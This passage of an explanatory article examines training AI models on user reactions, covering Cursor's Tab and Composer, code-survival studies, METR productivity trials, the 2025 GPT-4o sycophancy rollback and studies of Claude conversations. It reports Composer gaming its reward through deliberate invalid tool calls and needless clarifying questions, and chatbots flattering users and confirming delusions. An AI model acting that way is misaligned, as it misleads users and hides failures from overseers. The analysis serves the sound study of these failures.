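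0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only if p is above 25%. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when acceptance is likely enough. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because users of an older version were reacting to suggestions that the new one might not make. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, updates the model and releases it again. Each round takes one and a half to two hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

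Tab is a favourable case for learning from reactions because a programmer can see the whole suggestion, can easily ignore it, and usually knows what they were about to write. Still, pressing Tab only shows that the code looked right at that moment.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which can edit many files and run commands. Its main training takes place in simulated coding sessions, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). This training rewards code that is correct and concise and follows good practice. The user is much harder to simulate than the computer the agent works on, so Cursor added training on real sessions.

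In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor trains its Composer model on user reactions. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes) from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for any obvious decline, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

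In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the increase in persisting edits is relative and half of all edits persisted before, about one more edit in a hundred now persists. They also don't list the user reactions that make up the reward. If persistence and follow-up messages were among them, the model was trained on the same measures used to test it, so the gains are weaker evidence that users got better code.

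### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer could therefore avoid the penalty for a bad result by making an invalid call, and it learned to do this on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as bad. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how the company discovered the problem.

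The other failure arose because part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it had not written. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Such questions are useful if a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The company caught the problem because it was tracking how often Composer edited code and saw the rate fall sharply. It then changed the reward to stop the decline, though Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula.

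Tab's success and both failures happened because training penalized acting badly more than doing nothing. Tab should stay silent if it cannot predict the next edit. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug wants an attempt, and an agent that avoids difficult tasks can score well on a measure that excludes them.

Training in simulated sessions has similar problems. While training Composer 2, Cursor found that the model had begun to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. The company adds rewards to correct such habits when it notices them.

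Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make it harder for a model to exploit the reward unnoticed, and that each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is convincing for failures that annoy people, such as needless questions, but less so for failures that people like or cannot see, such as praise for a bad design or a hidden error message. The company also noticed the decline in editing because it was large enough to show up in an average, and harm to 2% of users might not be.

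### Does surviving code mean good code?

One of Cursor's measures is the Keep Rate, which Heule and Katz define in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature was probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report probably was not.

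The Keep Rate has two advantages over a click. It resembles a hindsight rating, because the user has had time to run the code, and it includes people who never press a feedback button. However, Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and many faults take longer to appear.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code after 215 open-source projects had accepted them. The lines that were later changed or deleted lasted a median of about 40 days. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits (recorded sets of changes) that modified agent-written code, compared with 32.5% for human code. Many of the other commits added features or made improvements, so a change is weak evidence that the original code was bad.

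Bad code can also survive for years if nobody touches that part of the project. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which files containing agent-written code someone would later modify. A file's size and recent history predicted this better than the code itself (0.78 versus 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1).

The result also depends on whether one counts lines or contributions. Rahman and colleagues imagine 100 contributions, one with 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later and 99 with 10 lines each that nobody changes. The share that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every contribution does.

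A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), analysed data from the same projects in 88 ways. Code from Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. Those comparisons treated every line as independent, but lines in the same project often change together. Correcting for this reduced the number to 3, no more than chance would produce. Code from more closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code written with AI received more follow-up changes within 30 and 90 days.

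These difficulties matter more when persistence is the reward than in an A/B test, where neglect and routine changes should affect both versions of a model about equally. A model trained on persistence could raise its Keep Rate by writing code so tangled that users hesitate to change it, much as the programs in Wen's experiment became harder to follow after training. Persistence is probably better evidence than a click that the code runs and does roughly what the user wanted, but it is weak evidence that the code is free of faults the user has not found.

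Other people may find some of those faults. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but code reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A developer who measures only the user's reactions would miss this extra work for the user's colleagues.

### Believing that AI saves time

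Programmers can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI, and the developers mostly used Cursor when AI was allowed.

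The developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The developers were selective, accepting fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so even after finishing a task they could not see how long it would otherwise have taken. Some also said that AI made the work less effortful, which is a real benefit that completion times do not measure.

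The slowdown finding is now dated. It came from developers who used early-2025 tools and averaged five years on their projects, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time needed by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero.

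Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, nevertheless consider these data unreliable. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to record their time. METR thinks AI was likely saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much.

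People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

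In November 2026, METR piloted a design that does not require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design measures the difference between the two models without relying on anyone's impression of it, but it does not measure how long the task would have taken without AI.

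## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

People who ask a chatbot about their plans or feelings often can't test its answers the way programmers can test code from Cursor's models by running it. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company started to withdraw the new version four days after its release began.

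### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly and telling them they were geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

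Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday the company began to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, also flattered people. Employees called it GG and the withdrawn version HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI did not restore an older version because GG was better at maths, science and coding.

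### How the new reward may have caused it

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first explanation, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a longer explanation on 2 May. It trains its chat models on several rewards at once, which reflect things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

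As an invented example, suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and an honest answer gets 0.5 more total reward than a flattering one. Three changes to the training each cut this lead by 0.2. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.3, so testing the changes separately reveals no problem. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training favours flattery.

In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also wrote that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. OpenAI described no experiment that retrained the model without the new reward, so its account cannot show how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.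 The simulated training by Williams and colleagues makes this plausible, but it doesn't measure what happened inside GPT-4o.

### Good numbers and uneasy testers

| Evidence | Result | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Generally good | Maths, coding, chat and personality, with no specific test of sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | Ratings, side-by-side choices and usage |
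| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Impressions from extended use |
| Public complaints after release | Obvious flattery | Answers that OpenAI's staff could read for themselves |

The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that three employees remembered a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the people in the A/B test liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

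This case doesn't establish that expert testers are generally more reliable than A/B tests. It became public because the testers were right, and we can't tell from it how often they feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. But their unease was a good reason to run a specific test before the release. Sycophancy could be measured directly, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

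### Why the averages looked good

A user who rates a compliment from ChatGPT cannot see what it tells everybody else, and so cannot tell whether it praises good and bad work almost equally often. Suppose an older version praises 80% of good business plans and 20% of bad ones. Its praise is four times as likely for a good plan as for a bad one, so it gives the user some evidence that the plan is good. A new version praises 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, so its praise is almost no evidence. Yet if half of the plans are bad, the share of users who hear praise rises from 50% to 92.5%. If users rate praise more highly than criticism, the new version easily wins the A/B test.

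People outside the test could look for the pattern. The user with the soggy cereal café already knew that the idea was bad, so they could judge ChatGPT by its reply. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found similar methods in Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users proposed deliberately weak business ideas, asked the same question in different ways, or compared ChatGPT's answer with another chatbot's. Few people run such checks when they ask about something they care about.

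Usage figures did not help either, because a rise in the number of people returning daily is poor evidence that users are better off. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful, because it is pleasant, or because they find it hard to stop. In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use it more.

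Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group, as in the simulation with 2% susceptible users. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if the new version made all 70 worse and they all stopped giving a thumbs-up, overall approval would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points.

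Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints that exposed the fault to OpenAI's "most vocal users", an unrepresentative group whose opinion was the opposite of the A/B testers'. The complaints were valuable because they came with examples. Anyone could see what went wrong by reading a published answer about soggy cereal, but not from a count of thumbs-ups on flattering answers.

### What a thumbs-down is good for

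OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful. People who are content with an answer have little reason to press thumbs-down, so a negative rating often points to an error, a misunderstanding or an unhelpful refusal by the model. Negative ratings are less useful against flattery, because people who enjoy it do not object. Some people will also press thumbs-down when the model correctly tells them they are wrong.

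OpenAI has since found a safer use for complaints. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test built from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Another AI model with web access checks the new model's claims, so the user's complaint determines which conversations to examine but not which answer counts as correct. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also measures whether a model repeats the particular error that the user reported, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This method works for facts that someone can look up, but it would not work as well for advice about a marriage.

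### Promises and later tests

In spring 2025, OpenAI promised to:

- test for sycophancy before releasing a model
- block a release over problems with behaviour, including personality, even if A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and possibly let volunteers try models early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback

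The first promise is the easiest to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests now measured sycophancy, which A/B testing had failed to detect in April.

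But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so some of the improvement may reflect a shift to flattery that the score doesn't detect. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises this worry, though it describes subtler flattery as a large improvement in the short term. Some users in the Reddit study still complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything.

OpenAI's later tests covered more than flattery. In October 2025, it published evaluations of emotional reliance on ChatGPT and of conversations about mental health. By May 2026, it was also simulating long conversations in which each user message depends on the model's previous reply, and checking online experiments for bad responses. In the simulations, GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference could be due to chance. The online check found no increase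 in undesirable responses. OpenAI said it would investigate why the results differed, which it had not done when it found a similar discrepancy before releasing HH in 2025.

OpenAI still learns from what users like. It trained GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers a question, on users' preferences, on when they switched models, and on measured correctness. OpenAI says in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. The company also faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The published scores don't show how much weight ratings have in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise about long-term satisfaction.

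In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that praises every plan would not meet that standard, even if users liked it.

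But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and OpenAI released HH anyway. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The tests are therefore better evidence of change than the new Model Spec is.

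### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and thousands of people protested. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. People protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X from the first days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

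In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional bond, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons. The percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the posts.

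One can read these protests as evidence that GPT-4o was valuable. It had been the default model for 451 days, so many protesters knew it well and could compare it with GPT-5. Their judgement was therefore more like a hindsight rating than a thumbs-up on a single answer. Many of the complaints were also practical. One commenter quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) said that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers as emotional support, and argue that removing all affirmation of this kind may be a mistake.

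On the other reading, the protests mainly show attachment. Someone GPT-4o had helped through depression would want it back, and so would someone who had stopped seeing friends because of it. If both are equally likely to protest, a protest doesn't show which of them is better off. Posts about users' rights don't show this either, because people can resent losing a choice whether or not it was good for them. In Lai's sample, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts.

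Users may also misjudge what they lost. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave three OpenAI models the same scripted messages in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. An automated judge scored GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini almost equally for empathy, at 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a minor, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages about self-harm, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. A user who has never been in a crisis would not notice this difference in crisis recognition.

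The loss of warmth that the protesters reported may still have been real. The judge was the researchers' own product, and it typically gave every model a 9 for empathy, which left little room to register a difference. GPT-5-mini was the smallest of the new models in the comparison, not the main GPT-5. The researchers also reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for programmers, where, according to Wu, the newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so they may not have tested the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users missed.

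The protesters were also a small and self-selected group. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose it, so the figure understates demand. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, since 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025 would be 800,000.

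To find out whether GPT-4o had been good for these people, someone would have had to measure how they were doing before they lost it and again some months later, since in the first weeks even a person who was better off without it might be grieving. OpenAI responded to what people said they wanted. The company says that this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is.

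## Thumbs-up ratings on conversations that may distort users' judgement

OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings as a reward gives developers good reason to ask what kinds of conversation people rate highly. Sharma and colleagues studied this using two sets of Claude conversations. They used 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025 to see how common certain risks are. To see how people reacted to those risks, they used 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025.

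### Risks to beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, gives the example of a user who is having trouble in their relationship and asks whether their partner is being manipulative.

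| What the conversation may distort | In the relationship example | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI agrees without question that the partner is manipulative | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot |
| Value judgements | The AI tells the user to put self-protection before communication | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements in general |
| Actions | The AI drafts a confrontational message and the user sends it as written | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

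A transcript seldom shows what the user truly values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, whether or not any occurred. Doctors have the same kind of potential by this standard, because patients depend on them for treatment and for understanding their own health. Whether that potential leads to harm depends on how the doctor uses it.

### Classifying conversations without reading them

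To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then followed written instructions to grade each risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also described what the user and the AI had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers to read.

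This procedure used a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that three outside institutions have since designed and run their own studies with it.

Severe cases were rare. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports them in 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, with milder cases in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software development made up roughly 40% of all use.

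To check the grading, a person labelled 50 conversations from the rated set for the three risks and four related factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and was within one grade 96% of the time. One commenter on the announcement suspected that false alarms alone could exceed such low rates, and the check cannot rule this out. If 1 conversation in 2,000 were truly severe and the model mislabelled another 1 in 3,000 as severe, the measured rate would be 1 in 1,200, and 40% of the "severe" cases would be mistakes. Detecting an error rate this small would take thousands of harmless conversations, and the researchers had deliberately filled their 50 with severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

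### Riskier conversations got more thumbs-ups

Of all the rated conversations, 79.8% got a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, whether of users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it is not only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

The summaries suggest that people were pleased because they usually got what they had asked for. Most of the risk to users' beliefs came from Claude agreeing with them, and it rarely made things up. Users who thought that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them asked "am I crazy?" and got replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Others asked for a script before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to, and Claude supplied the wording, emojis and timing ("wait 3-4 hours").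 Few users in either group objected.

If users give risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than other conversations, reviewing only the thumbs-downs is a poor way to find the risky ones. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of 10,000 rated conversations are risky, and that 85% of the risky conversations get a thumbs-up, compared with 80% of all conversations. Then 75 of the 500 risky conversations get a thumbs-down, out of 2,000 thumbs-downs in total. Risky conversations make up 3.75% of the thumbs-downs, compared with about 5% of a random sample.

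It is much less certain that users liked the conversations because of the risk. Only an experiment that assigns answers at random could show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The grading instructions also create a link between risk and thumbs-up ratings, because the model is supposed to treat a case as less serious if the user pushes back. People who accept whatever Claude tells them are therefore more likely to end up in the risky group, and they probably press thumbs-up more readily too.

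Timing may also explain some of the gap. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared approval of risky conversations with the average for the whole period, which includes the earlier months when approval was lower. But even if every risky conversation had taken place in the month with the highest approval, timing would have raised their expected approval by only about four percentage points.

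The safer conclusion is that thumbs ratings do not help identify conversations that may distort users' judgement. If users had noticed and disliked these risks, their ratings of such conversations should have been lower than average, but they were not.

### Noticed and unnoticed harm

In some conversations, the potential distortion had visibly occurred. Claude found signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 1 in 2,100 conversations in the December sample. It found signs that users had done something that did not fit their values in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates are probably higher, because many people never return to tell a chatbot how things went.

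In these conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave thumbs-ups more often than average, but those who had taken actions or adopted value judgements that were not their own did so much less often than average.

This is probably because only some of the users knew anything had gone wrong. Those with false beliefs thanked Claude with remarks like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships, lost money or prepared public announcements about a conspiracy, and most kept believing in it. By contrast, many users who sent a message Claude had drafted wrote things like "I regretted it instantly". Both groups could suffer serious harm, but usually only the second group blamed the conversation.

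The low ratings partly result from how the researchers found these cases. The model often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who has just told Claude "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. People who regretted a message but never came back to report it do not appear in this group, and any thumbs-up they gave still counts in Claude's favour. The result for value judgements is the weakest, because the December sample contained no such cases and the researchers could not find any confirmed examples on which to test the classifier.

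Even so, the contrast suggests that hindsight ratings would catch many regretted messages but few false beliefs, since a user who believes there is a plot against them will probably still believe it next week. To find that kind of harm, a developer has to check what the AI told the user against evidence from outside the conversation.

### A preference model and 360 invented conversations

Developers seldom train directly on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They tested it on invented conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting reply, such as a request to confirm a conspiracy theory or to make a decision for the user. They generated 3,600 of these and kept the 360 that most often drew distorting replies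 from a model instructed to validate and direct the user.

They then used best-of-N sampling, a simple way to see what a preference model rewards without training anything. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. The larger N is, the more the chosen answer reflects what the preference model rewards.

Suppose half of a model's answers are distorting and a preference model picks the best of four (N = 4). A preference model that always ranks distorting answers lowest picks one only if all four are distorting, which happens 6% of the time (0.5⁴). One that always ranks them highest picks one 94% of the time. One that ranks answers without regard to distortion picks a distorting answer 50% of the time, however large N is.

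Sharma and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge which were distorting. They then compared the real preference model with the two extreme ones. As the real model chose from more answers, the share of distorting answers it picked neither rose nor fell substantially, much as with the indifferent model. One might have expected a rise from the thumbs ratings, and there may have been none because training emphasised honesty and harmlessness. But a developer who wants fewer distorting answers cannot rely on this preference model to reduce them. Sharma and colleagues propose including effects on users' autonomy in the reward.

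The published examples raise doubts about what counted as distorting. In one, a user who is tired, hungry and behind on a report writes, "just decide for me". One answer tells them to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model gave the first a score of 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the sigmoid of the difference between the scores gives the probability of preference, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. Opus 4.5, the judge, had labelled the first answer as disempowering, yet the advice in both is nearly the same and the user had asked for a decision. The researchers also found that the judge's labels were noisy and sometimes differed between answers with no apparent difference.

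Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply want to let someone else decide, and they do not regard deference as harmful in itself. A parent dealing with a child's tantrum, for example, may be glad of an instruction. In such cases a thumbs-up could accurately reflect that the conversation helped. But a user who would approve of having deferred and one who would later regret it can leave identical transcripts and ratings.

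### Who presses the buttons, and about what

Users volunteer all of these ratings, and their reasons for doing so can change. As models get better at programming, fewer users have a broken answer to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. The share of rated conversations about software fell over the year. Sharma and colleagues mention this shift in feedback as one possible reason why risky conversations became more common in the rated set, particularly after May 2025.

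The same shift makes another of their findings harder to interpret. In mental health and psychology, the rate of risky conversations was higher in months when the subject was more popular among rated conversations (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). Both figures rose over the year, and any two rising series will correlate, so this may not mean that risk attracts users.

People may also use other channels for their most serious complaints. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features and show how they would report it in a prototype. Participants readily chose the thumbs for an unhelpful or irrelevant answer. When the problem seemed potentially harmful or technical, some first looked for a reporting option or customer support instead, or wanted to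 tell the chatbot itself. This was especially common among those who saw the thumbs as only a vote. The study was too small to show how often this happens, and the problems were imagined, but it suggests that a count of thumbs-downs may miss some of the worst cases.

Feedback forms can add to the problem. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. All the multiple-choice forms had categories for poor quality, but only some had one for harm, bias or offensive content. In the eBay tests, people disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to the latest output or to the whole feature. A thumbs-up in a long conversation with Claude may be just as ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues treated it as a rating of the entire conversation, but the user may have meant only the last answer.

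Some dissatisfied users give no feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that people tended to withdraw instead of explaining what was wrong when an assistant drifted from what they wanted. One participant said that correcting it "just goes even more down a hole".

### Likes and wellbeing

The Claude data don't measure users' wellbeing, but a recent experiment collected both thumbs-up ratings and wellbeing scores. In *Supporting Without Taking Over*, Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026) had 401 people spend at least 15 minutes writing about what they were grateful for, with help from an AI system. Participants answered questions about their wellbeing before and after writing. In one version, the AI asked questions to help them reflect, and they could give each question a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the other, it suggested words and sentences, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

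The table gives the correlations between these reactions and other measures. An asterisk marks those that were statistically significant.

| Measure | Share of rated questions liked (110 people) | Share of suggestions accepted (199 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the user experience | 0.33* | 0.22* |
| Sense that the text was their own rather than the AI's | −0.04 | −0.43* |
| Change in life satisfaction | 0.07 | 0.14 |
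| Change in balance of good and bad feelings | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Change in gratitude | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Change in feeling moved or uplifted | −0.09 | 0.03 |

People who liked more of the questions thought better of the tool, but their wellbeing did not improve detectably more than other people's. The same was true of those who pressed Tab to accept more suggestions, and they also felt less ownership of the text. Likes and accepted suggestions are therefore some evidence of how pleasant and useful the tool seemed, but little evidence of whether it benefited the person.

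The evidence against a link with wellbeing is not strong, however. With only 110 people, the true correlation between likes and the balance of feelings could be as high as about 0.3, nearly the same as the correlation between likes and user experience. Participants also liked about 86% of the questions they rated, which left little variation between participants and made any correlation harder to detect. And a questionnaire given straight after the exercise cannot detect benefits that take weeks to appear.

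Average ratings of the two versions were more informative. The version that suggested text got better ratings for user experience and also improved people's balance of feelings more. A developer who chose by these ratings would have picked the version that did more for people's mood, although its users gave the AI more of the credit for what they had written.

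## Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Several teams have tested whether people like flattery itself and how it affects them, which the ratings of Claude conversations could not show. They randomly gave people either flattering advice about personal conflicts or advice that was critical or neutral.

### Imagined conflicts with a known verdict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

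The first experiment, with 804 people, used four posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum but not GPT-4o. In one post, a couple who are six weeks pregnant share the news at a family Christmas. The host's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Participants imagined that they had written the post and read one AI reply. Some read that they were not in the wrong and had handled things "as cautiously as possible", while others read that they were in the wrong and had shown "a lack of consideration".

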